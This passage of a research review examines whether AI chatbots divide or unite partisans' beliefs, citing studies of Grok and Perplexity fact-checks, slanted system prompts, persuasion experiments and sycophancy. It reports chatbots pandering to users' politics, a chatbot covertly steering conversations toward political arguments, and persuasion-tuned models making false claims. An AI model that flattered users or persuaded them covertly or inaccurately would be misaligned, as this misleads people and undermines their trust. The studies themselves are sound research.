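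Tailoring therefore doesn't have to divide people. This chatbot changed its sources and rhetoric from one person to the next but kept the verdict the same. However, Proma and colleagues told it in advance which statements were true, and an ordinary chatbot isn't given that information. The effect was also similar across demographic groups, so, as with the conspiracy experiments, it is better evidence that chatbots can make people more accurate than that they can narrow the gap between groups.

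### Objections and replies

Chatbots that draw people toward expert opinion may also draw them toward experts' mistakes. Matthews himself says that television brought Americans together around a "limited and slanted consensus". In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Banjo (2026), in *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, complains that chatbots now give everyone a "fading center-left consensus". Banjo's example is a list of business books that a friend got from Claude, which is more a matter of taste than of fact, but chatbots could spread a mistaken medical or economic claim in the same way. If every chatbot repeated the same mistake, readers would not see the disagreement between sources that gives them a reason to check.

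Noah Smith accepts in a footnote to the Asia Times essay that people can all agree and still be wrong. He argues that social media is worse because it rewards people for spreading outrage. This is a reasonable argument for preferring chatbots to X as a source of facts. But the argument depends on the experts and reporters whose work chatbots summarize staying in business, and Vox warns that chatbots are already taking revenue from news organizations.

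Matthews's main doubt is that chatbots may flatter their users, though he suspects that only a minority of users, after long conversations, get a chatbot that simply agrees with them.

Another objection is that chatbots will draw people towards shared facts only as long as those who configure them want this. The Argument calls control over these systems "the open question", and Vox imagines an authoritarian government ordering every major chatbot to support its story. Defenders reply, much as Hanania does, that political meddling makes a model worse at the work customers pay for. The conspiracy experiments weaken this reply, because Claude, Gemini and Grok argued persuasively for false theories when instructed to, without retraining. An instruction that applied only to political questions would not affect the summaries a model writes for a law firm.

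Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, object to this kind of prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They mainly criticize forecasts about superhuman AI, but their argument applies here too. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. In their view, AI's effects will depend on how it interacts with institutions such as markets, bureaucracies and democracy, and researchers can study those effects as they happen but cannot predict them. They also note that statistical models do worst on rare or new situations, which suggests that chatbots will be least reliable on breaking news and minor local races.

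The history the optimists rely on supports Farrell and Shalizi. Noah Smith attributes the television consensus to a shortage of broadcast frequencies, which protected the big networks from competition. He notes that a federal rule, the Fairness Doctrine, also required broadcasters to be even-handed. Fox News and MSNBC appeared after cable removed the shortage. Printing had mixed effects too. Matthews treats it as the classic diverging technology, but The Argument points out that it also spread a standard form of English and made centralized government easier.

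Matthews can answer that he calls his theory provisional and limits it to chatbots "as they exist now". That makes it a claim about present conditions, in which a few companies sell much the same general product to people of all political views.

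## Whether partisans use different chatbots and get different answers

Matthews's prediction depends on Democrats and Republicans using much the same chatbots and getting much the same answers. X offers a way to check both, because users there publicly ask two companies' chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, whether posts are true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. Fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all requests to the two chatbots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events.

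### Who asks which chatbot

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. X accounts carry no party registration, so the researchers had to estimate each user's politics and will have misclassified some. Random errors would make the two audiences look more alike than they are, so such errors are unlikely to explain the split. A surplus of Republicans on X can't explain it either, because it would have given both chatbots a Republican audience. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, also found no meaningful surplus.

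Politics may not be the only reason partisans use different chatbots. Gender may explain part of the difference. In Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini, Copilot and Grok*, 11% of men and 4% of women said they use Grok, and American men vote Republican more often than women do. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup data on workers, shows how such partisan differences can mislead. Early in 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education. People's reasons for using a particular chatbot matter less to their beliefs than what it tells them.

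Users from both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. Republicans were therefore often checking posts from their own side, whether because they doubted them or because they hoped to get a confirmation they could show to others.

Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier research with other judges had found the same pattern. Community Notes, X's system of volunteer-written corrections, displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In the 2025 paper, it flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The chatbots' ratings cover only posts that somebody questioned, so they don't measure how accurate each party's posts are in general. But they do show that Grok, despite its "not woke" configuration, often told its mostly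 Republican audience that their own side was wrong. Its sources may explain this. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that Grok still relied on outlets that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters.

### How often the two chatbots agree

Renault and colleagues compared the two chatbots with each other on posts both had rated, and with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

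| Comparison | Posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | Rated by both chatbots | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | Sample of 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | Sample of 100 | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other | Sample of 100 | 64.0% |

On 13.6% of the posts that both chatbots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false. On another 33.8%, they differed less sharply, for example when one gave a clear verdict and the other a mixed one. The chatbots agreed almost four times as often as they gave opposite verdicts.

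Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, but it was not necessarily wrong in the other cases, because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other in more than a third of comparisons. Many posts mix true and false claims or leave out context, and careful people rate them differently. Grok's agreement rate was 9.5 points below the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other, and Perplexity's was 6.3 points below. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its developer interface did not differ significantly from that rate.

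The September 2026 revision of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) counts 1,555,275 requests and still finds that people who ask Grok lean Republican and people who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. On 188 posts rated by three hired fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

None of these percentages alone shows whether the parties are getting rival sets of facts, because that depends on which party the disagreements favor. Suppose both chatbots rate 1,000 posts and contradict each other on 136, a rate of 13.6%. If Grok gives the answer that suits Republicans on 68 of those and Perplexity does on the other 68, the contradictions favor neither party overall. If Grok does so on 120 of the 136, its users are getting a consistently more Republican account of events.

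Disagreements between the chatbots would do some harm even if they favoured neither party overall. If Republicans believed Grok and Democrats believed Perplexity, they would hold opposite beliefs about all 136 posts. Both chatbots tend to fault Republican posts, which makes a strong partisan pattern in their disagreements less likely. A mild one is still possible, because Grok could fault Republicans more often than Democrats and still be more lenient with Republicans than Perplexity is.

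In a more recent comparison, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had one of Perplexity's models judge a sample of the same posts. Among posts it could resolve, the Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both figures are much higher than the 52.6% in the 2025 data, mainly because they leave out posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict. The rate of flat contradiction works out at about 18%, compared with about 21% in the 2025 data once milder differences are set aside, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures are.

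Two chatbots can also agree and both be wrong. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites an early version of the Renault study in which the chatbots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading. Chatbots are particularly weak on breaking news. Mantzarlis lists the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran among the events about which Grok confidently spread falsehoods, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar errors during an earlier conflict.

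Newer models differ far more when someone asks them how to vote. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a test by Convovo, a design studio, which told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, and they agreed on fewer than 10% of races. OpenAI objects that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A voting recommendation also isn't a factual claim, so the sources behind it are more relevant to whether users get different facts. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. A user who asked the same model what a candidate had done in office might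 get facts selected by the same groups.

### What the chatbot's name does

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, using an analysis planned in advance. Seeing chatbots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

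This result is direct evidence that the parties may not believe the same chatbot equally, a possibility that Burn-Murdoch's simulation left out. On X, the chatbot replies from its own account, so its name is always visible and the named version of the experiment is closer to what users see there. The result also complicates rules that would make companies label their chatbots.

Perplexity's requesters also leaned towards one party, but participants didn't divide over its name, so a partisan audience is apparently not enough to make people treat a chatbot as partisan. Grok may differ because of Musk's political prominence, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

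### What people use Grok for

People use Grok on X for more than fact-checking. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed a random sample of 169,137 exchanges in many languages from March to May 2025. Users wanted general information in 36.6% of them, verification in 17.8%, and an opinion or help with an argument in 12.5%. Politics came up in 38%. About 77% of the users appeared only once, although a random sample will miss many repeat requests. Grok's replies usually reached few people, so they probably influence mainly the person who asked.

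Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok from March to October 2025 for *@GrokSet* and found that users often asked it to settle disputes about elections, wars and vaccines. One user asked it to choose between three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence and credibility, and it gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Within the same conversation, Grok's posts drew an estimated 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Users therefore seem to dispute its public answers less often than each other's.

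People who ask Grok about a post don't always trust it. Wack and Warren classed 24.4% of the requests they studied as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called slightly more than half (51.4%) true, and the share was nearly identical for politics. Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers, which makes the rest hard to check.

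Grok may also be displacing Community Notes, a system that requires agreement between political camps. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how Community Notes would have fared without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop in proposed notes but don't claim that Grok caused it. Speed would be one reason for users to switch. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed note.

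### Chatbot choice outside X

National surveys give little sign that Republicans and Democrats have split between chatbots on the same scale. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Counting independents who lean towards each party, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. Only 13% of adults used them to get news.

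Republicans and Democrats could use chatbots at equal rates but choose different products, though market shares limit how much their choices can differ. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 8% use Grok. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 45% of the sample. Even if every Grok user came from that group, only about 18% of the group would use Grok. When Ipsos (2026) asked about the previous week, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT, 5% Grok and 2% Perplexity. In EMI Research Solutions' *Who knows generative AI*, a market research firm's blog post, 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were familiar with ChatGPT, though familiarity is a weaker measure than use.

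Trust in AI companies has become more partisan, with Republicans more trusting than Democrats, contrary to what makers of conservative chatbots would expect. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, when Republicans were also significantly more likely to trust most AI companies. If people chose chatbots by how much they trusted the maker, Democrats would have more reason than Republicans to leave ChatGPT. The split between Grok and Perplexity so far looks limited to two minor chatbots on one social network.

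### What requests on X leave out

Most conversations with chatbots are private, and people may behave differently in them. Someone who tags Grok under an opponent's post has an audience and may want to win an argument, while someone filling in a ballot at home may just want to know what a county assessor does. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that Americans who ask Claude about politics mostly want information, not recommendations, and ask for more of it near elections. The study by He and colleagues doesn't show which chatbots partisans use in private, because participants chose between a left and a right chatbot that the researchers supplied.

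Public requests also don't show what people believe after reading the reply. The survey experiment measured this, but its participants had not sought a fact-check. Users who seek one may be more open to the answer, or may have already decided which answer they will accept.

The chatbots have also changed since Renault and colleagues collected data for the main study, which covers Grok and Perplexity as they worked in 2025. By October 2026 Convovo was testing Grok 4.7, and Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Grok's answers and audience may therefore both have shifted.

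## What slanted chatbots do to the beliefs of allies and opponents

He et al. ran the most direct before-and-after test of whether a slanted chatbot changes what people believe. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, checked the headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot, and rated them again. A chatbot is congruent if its politics match its user's and incongruent if they oppose them.

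### Two chatbots, assigned or chosen

The two chatbots ran on the same model but had different system prompts and could search different outlets. The other instructions were the same for both. Each answer had to open with a verdict, stay under 300 words and cite at least three articles from the permitted outlets. The researchers showed participants examples of each chatbot's outlets but didn't tell them that either chatbot was liberal or conservative.

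The 132 headlines were recent, with equal numbers of true and false ones favouring each party. A separate group of 356 people had judged which party each headline would help if it were true. Each participant rated eight headlines.

In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots in random order, one for four headlines and the other for the remaining four. In the second, 293 people picked one chatbot and used it for all eight. The researchers measured the change in trust on a five-point scale:

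trust change = trust after using the chatbot − trust before

They also calculated how far each participant stood from the chatbot politically:

political distance = |participant's politics − chatbot's politics as the participant saw them|

Both terms use seven-point scales, so a slightly liberal participant who thought a chatbot was moderate had a distance of 1.

Neither experiment had a group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some people would probably change a few ratings the second time anyway, but that wouldn't explain why trust generally moved toward the chatbot's verdict.

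### Trust follows the verdict, right or wrong

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change with assigned chatbots | Change with chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

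*Average change in trust on a five-point scale.*

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell about as far as it rose after a correct verdict. Participants were less swayed when a chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, which raised trust by less than half a point. The averages for wrong verdicts are less certain because the chatbots made few mistakes.

If people follow verdicts this closely, the gap between liberals and conservatives should depend mainly on how often their chatbots give different verdicts. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that every liberal uses the left chatbot, which is right about 90% of true headlines, and every conservative uses the right chatbot, which is right about 83%. Both figures are within the ranges that He and colleagues observed. If every other verdict is wrong and both groups respond as people did in the second experiment,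 their trust in true headlines changes as follows:

Liberals: 0.90 × 1.09 − 0.10 × 1.02 = 0.88

Conservatives: 0.83 × 1.09 − 0.17 × 1.02 = 0.73

The gap is 0.15 points. If the right chatbot were correct only half the time, conservatives' trust would rise by just 0.04 points and the gap would be 0.84.

The experiments could not produce a gap like the second one. Both chatbots cited fact-checkers where they could and were usually right, so participants mostly got the same facts with a different slant. The experiments therefore tested slanted framing more than slanted facts. A chatbot like Gab's Arya, which is instructed to deny well-established facts, could affect the gap much more.

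An older experiment shows how much a chatbot's effect depends on the quality of its verdicts. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search and no political instructions. It judged only 3 of the 20 true headlines correctly, called 4 false and gave uncertain verdicts on the rest. Its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, but fact-checks by humans did. When it called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by about 13 percentage points. The model is long obsolete, but in this case a chatbot with no deliberate slant did more harm than the two slanted chatbots with good sources.

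### Allies and opponents respond much alike

Whether the chatbot shared the user's politics made little difference. In the first experiment, users' trust in true headlines rose slightly more with a chatbot that shared their politics than with one that didn't, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible. They found no such difference for false headlines.

The political distance between user and chatbot mattered more when a true headline suited the other side. For example, a liberal checking a headline that flattered Republicans gained less trust in it if the chatbot seemed very conservative than if it seemed closer to the centre. Perhaps people discount answers that favour the source's own side. That would not apply when a very conservative chatbot confirmed good news for Democrats, and the researchers found no significant effect of distance in such cases.

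He and colleagues suggest that people tend to see AI as objective even when they notice its slant. The chatbots in their study had no brand or famous owner, and this may be less true of famous products, since Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks attributed to Grok in a survey experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand.

### What happened when people chose

In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals picked the left chatbot, but only 64.2% of conservatives picked the right one. Among moderates, 75.4% picked the left one. This is good evidence that people choose along political lines when offered two partisan chatbots, though more than a third of conservatives picked the left one. The experiment doesn't show how many people would give up a general chatbot for a partisan one, because participants weren't offered a general chatbot.

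In the same experiment, a small gap opened between liberals' and conservatives' trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. The comparison covers only headlines that the chatbots labelled correctly, so the right-leaning chatbot's extra mistakes cannot explain the gap. Including those mistakes would probably have widened it, since most conservatives were using that chatbot.

The other true headlines were ones that fact-checkers had investigated. Liberals trusted these more than conservatives did before using a chatbot, and the difference was about the same size afterwards. Letting people choose their chatbot may therefore have created a small gap in trust of reputable news without widening the existing gap over fact-checked headlines. When the researchers assigned the chatbots in the first experiment, they found no significant gap over reputable news, which also suggests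 that choice mattered. But they did not test whether the two experiments differed on this point, and the analysis combines users of both chatbots, so it cannot show that the right chatbot held back conservatives' trust.

### Slant without false facts

Two other studies tested framing more deliberately, though both measured opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to each message made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants didn't know which version they had. In one task, they discussed obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and the chatbot gave them feedback on their budget.

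Democrats with the conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7% of the money away from education and gave veterans 5.5% more. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6% and raised education by 5.0%. Compared with the neutral version, chatbots that shared people's politics also significantly changed both parties' budgets in all four areas. In this task, the parties moved further apart when each used a chatbot that shared its politics and closer together when each used the other side's.

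The results on obscure subjects were less symmetrical. The conservative chatbot made Democrats more favourable to ideas that conservatives usually support, but had no significant effect on Republicans, many of whom already agreed. On subjects that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved both groups to the left, and the liberal chatbot did not move them any further.

All three chatbots used similar persuasive techniques and differed mostly in emphasis, with the conservative one talking more about safety and the liberal one more about fairness. About 54% of people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing protected them. But the groups were small, and people who notice bias may differ from others in many ways. A warning from someone else may work better, as the title of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*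 (2026) suggests.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short historical accounts instead of talking with a chatbot. The accounts covered the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. They came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

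Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for readers of the default summaries, 3.67 for readers of the liberal ones and 3.36 for readers of the conservative ones. Even the default lean had a measurable effect on readers as a whole, although the effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

The liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts, whereas the conservative version clearly moved only conservatives. This has an odd consequence for the gap between the two sides:

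| What people read instead of Wikipedia | Liberals | Conservatives | Growth in the opinion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the liberal version | +0.21 | +0.19 | 0.02 |
| Everyone reads the conservative version | about 0 | −0.17 | about 0.17 |
| Each side reads its own version | +0.21 | −0.17 | 0.38 |

*Calculated from the effects that Shu and colleagues estimated for each group. Positive numbers mean more liberal opinions.*

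Sorting widens the gap most, which fits the argument that the divide will grow. But a single source that everyone reads can also widen it if only one side is receptive. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have clashed with GPT-4o's own leanings and produced less convincing text. If so, a different model might produce a different pattern.

These effects are small, and the researchers looked for them where they were most likely to appear. Karell told Dolan (2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*) that they would probably have found no effect for familiar events such as the September 11 attacks, because people already have firm views about them. Karell also thinks the effects could add up with repeated chatbot use, but nobody has tested this.

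### Chatbots told to persuade

Two studies published in December 2025 used chatbots that openly argued for a side. The *Nature* study, by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, covered national elections in three countries. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

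People who already agreed with a chatbot had less room to shift further toward its side. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* says that talking to an allied chatbot strengthened people's views, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says it had little effect. Both descriptions could fit a small increase. Partisans who talk only to allied chatbots may therefore not move much further apart, at least in their support for candidates.

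A slanted chatbot could change people's factual beliefs even when it doesn't change their vote. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Rand told Scientific American, for *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, that this was especially true of the pro-Trump model. A Trump supporter might finish such a conversation with the same voting intention and several new false beliefs. The published accounts describe how people's support for candidates changed, but not which of the chatbots' claims they believed.

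The study in *Science* examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. A preprint of the study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports that 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured how far people agreed with a statement of political opinion, and used another model to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims. That model's ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

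Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average chatbot in the study.

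The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Rand attributes the false claims to chatbots running out of accurate facts when pushed to produce many. The problem is therefore partly avoidable, since someone who configures a slanted chatbot gains little from false claims as such. But someone who cares only about persuading people also has no strong reason to remove the false claims.

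### Chatbots that break partisan expectations

A chatbot with a political identity can also reduce hostility. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues' *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

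Partisans expect agreement from their own side and disagreement from the other. Chatbots that broke this pattern reduced polarization compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Affective polarization was 5.3 points lower among participants who talked to an opposing-party chatbot that agreed with them (the average before the experiment was 47.5). These participants also saw a difference between the parties' positions on the issue they had discussed that was 9.6 points smaller.

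A disagreeing ally reduced affective polarization by 3.1 points, but mainly because participants felt colder towards their own party, so it is debatable whether this counts as an improvement. Participants' views on the issue did not change significantly in any condition.

These results compare the unexpected chatbots with an agreeing ally, so they don't show that the unexpected chatbots calmed people down in absolute terms. Some of the difference could come from the agreeing ally making people more partisan. Under either explanation, the agreeing ally looks worst for partisanship. Yet people found the unexpected conversations less satisfying, and most participants in the second experiment of He and colleagues chose a chatbot on their own side, so a company selling agreeing opponents might have trouble finding customers.

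Some beliefs about political opponents can be checked against surveys of what Democrats and Republicans think. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that represented the other party about environmental policy. Their beliefs about that party became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards it. Democrats started with larger misperceptions and gained more. The people whose beliefs improved most also tended to warm up most. These effects depended on the chatbot portraying the other party fairly, and one that presented a caricature could presumably do the opposite.

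### How long the effects last

| Experiment | What it measured | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Trust in headlines, the closest to factual belief | No follow-up |
| Fisher and colleagues | Opinions and budget choices | No follow-up |
| Shu and colleagues | Opinions | No follow-up |
| *Nature* study, described by Science News | Support for candidates | Weaker but still evident after a month |
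| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on policy | 36% to 42% of the effect left after a month |
| Kim and colleagues | Feelings and perceptions of each party | Almost all gone after a month or more |

The experiment closest to measuring factual beliefs has no follow-up, so it cannot show whether a gap that opens during one session lasts until the next day. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one effect lasted at least four weeks: people who had met a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from them on the issue.

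Changes in opinion seem to last longer than changes in feeling. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. The AI's effect was much smaller by then but still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

Researchers had asked people to have all these conversations. Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that many people would choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot in everyday life, according to Smithsonian magazine. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a situation closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, participants used a chatbot that tried to work arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into conversations on other subjects. This had little effect on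 their political views.

The researchers added suggested economic and financial topics to the chatbot's home page to prompt more conversations about the subject, but 40% of the participants who were supposed to encounter it still hadn't by the end. This is good evidence that a chatbot has trouble steering people towards politics when they want to talk about something else. It is less reassuring about people who ask a slanted chatbot political questions, because they raise the subject themselves.

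## Whether one chatbot tells different users different facts

A liberal and a conservative who both use ChatGPT may get different accounts of the same event if ChatGPT adjusts its answers to what it has learned about each of them. This divide could arise without partisan chatbots or users choosing chatbots that match their politics.

### How tailoring arises

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Much of this probably comes from post-training, in which companies ask people to compare two answers to the same question and train the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree as well as to be right. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that training on human ratings can make sycophancy worse. It also cites separate research in which sycophancy increased with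 model size and instruction tuning, including on political questions where the model was told the user was liberal or conservative.

To tailor a political answer, a chatbot also needs some sign of the user's politics. Some users state their politics, and others reveal them by writing "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", or by asking a leading question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a non-political example: a chatbot is likely to say yes whether someone asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Many chatbots also remember earlier conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models guessed people's political views from their real chat histories, and the people tended to rate the guesses as somewhat or very accurate.

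In an invented example, two people ask a chatbot whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. One has been complaining that officials brush off questions about ballot security. The chatbot tells this person that many Americans share the concern, that investigators found no credible evidence of widespread illegal voting, and that Fox News has covered the subject. When asked how confident it is that the election was secure, it says 85 out of 100. The other person has been complaining about politicians who spread fraud stories. The chatbot tells this person "no", recommends reading NPR, and gives its confidence as 98. Neither answer contains a false statement, but if both people take the numbers at face value, their confidence that the election was secure will differ by 13 points.

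### Simulated users argue with ChatGPT and Grok

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and Grok for this behaviour. The researchers had another language model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, play five characters ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist. Each character argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, without stating its ideology. It tried to win the chatbot over and ended the conversation with a codeword indicating whether it thought it had succeeded or had given up. The researchers ran every combination of character and tone 100 times.

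The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's original view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. The simulated users rarely abandoned their own positions.

This figure is weaker evidence about facts than it seems. On vaccines, for example, the populist argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal argued that medical professionals should decide whether vaccines are safe. A chatbot can accept both arguments without contradicting itself. The codewords also record only what the simulated user thought had happened.

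The researchers came closer to measuring facts by asking the chatbot the same factual questions at the end of every session, while it could still draw on the whole argument.

| Question | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in the 2020 presidential election? | Clear "no" to the populist in 60–70% of answers, to centrists and liberals in over 85% | Clear "no" to the populist in about 65%, to liberals in about 75% |
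| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | "No" in almost every answer to everyone | "No" in over 90% of most answers, but 85–90% to the populist in two tones |
| What is the main cause of global warming? | Natural causes mentioned in under 10%, with no political pattern | Natural causes mentioned in under 20%, slightly more often to conservatives |

*Approximate figures from Bisbee and colleagues.*

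Only the election question produced a clear political pattern, and the chatbots mostly changed how firmly they answered it. A conservative was more likely to hear about "concerns" or "allegations" before learning that investigators had found no evidence. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adjust where a question leaves room for hedging, and that a soft answer about vaccines would look too much like medical misinformation. Answers varied more when the chatbots had to give a number from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's stated confidence that the 2020 elections were secure differed even between the populist and the mainstream conservative.

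The chatbots' reading recommendations differed more sharply. About 95% of Grok's recommendations of outlets that AllSides rates as right-wing went to the two conservative characters, and about 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets went to the two liberal ones. Such recommendations may matter more than a hedged sentence, because a user who follows them will get a different selection of stories, much as Fox and CNN viewers do. Restaurant suggestions also varied. The progressive activist received 39% of ChatGPT's suggestions for health-food restaurants, when an even split among the five characters would have been 20%.

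### Tests that state the user's politics

A chatbot can adjust its answers more easily when it is told the user's politics. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, La Banca (2026) describes a Brazilian test of 21 models, including versions of GPT, Grok, Llama and Gemini. Researchers at the State University of Campinas asked each model about contested Brazilian issues three times, once without describing the user, once for a left-leaning user and once for a right-leaning user. All 21 models moved towards the user's side. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano moved the most and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the least, and model size didn't fully explain the differences.

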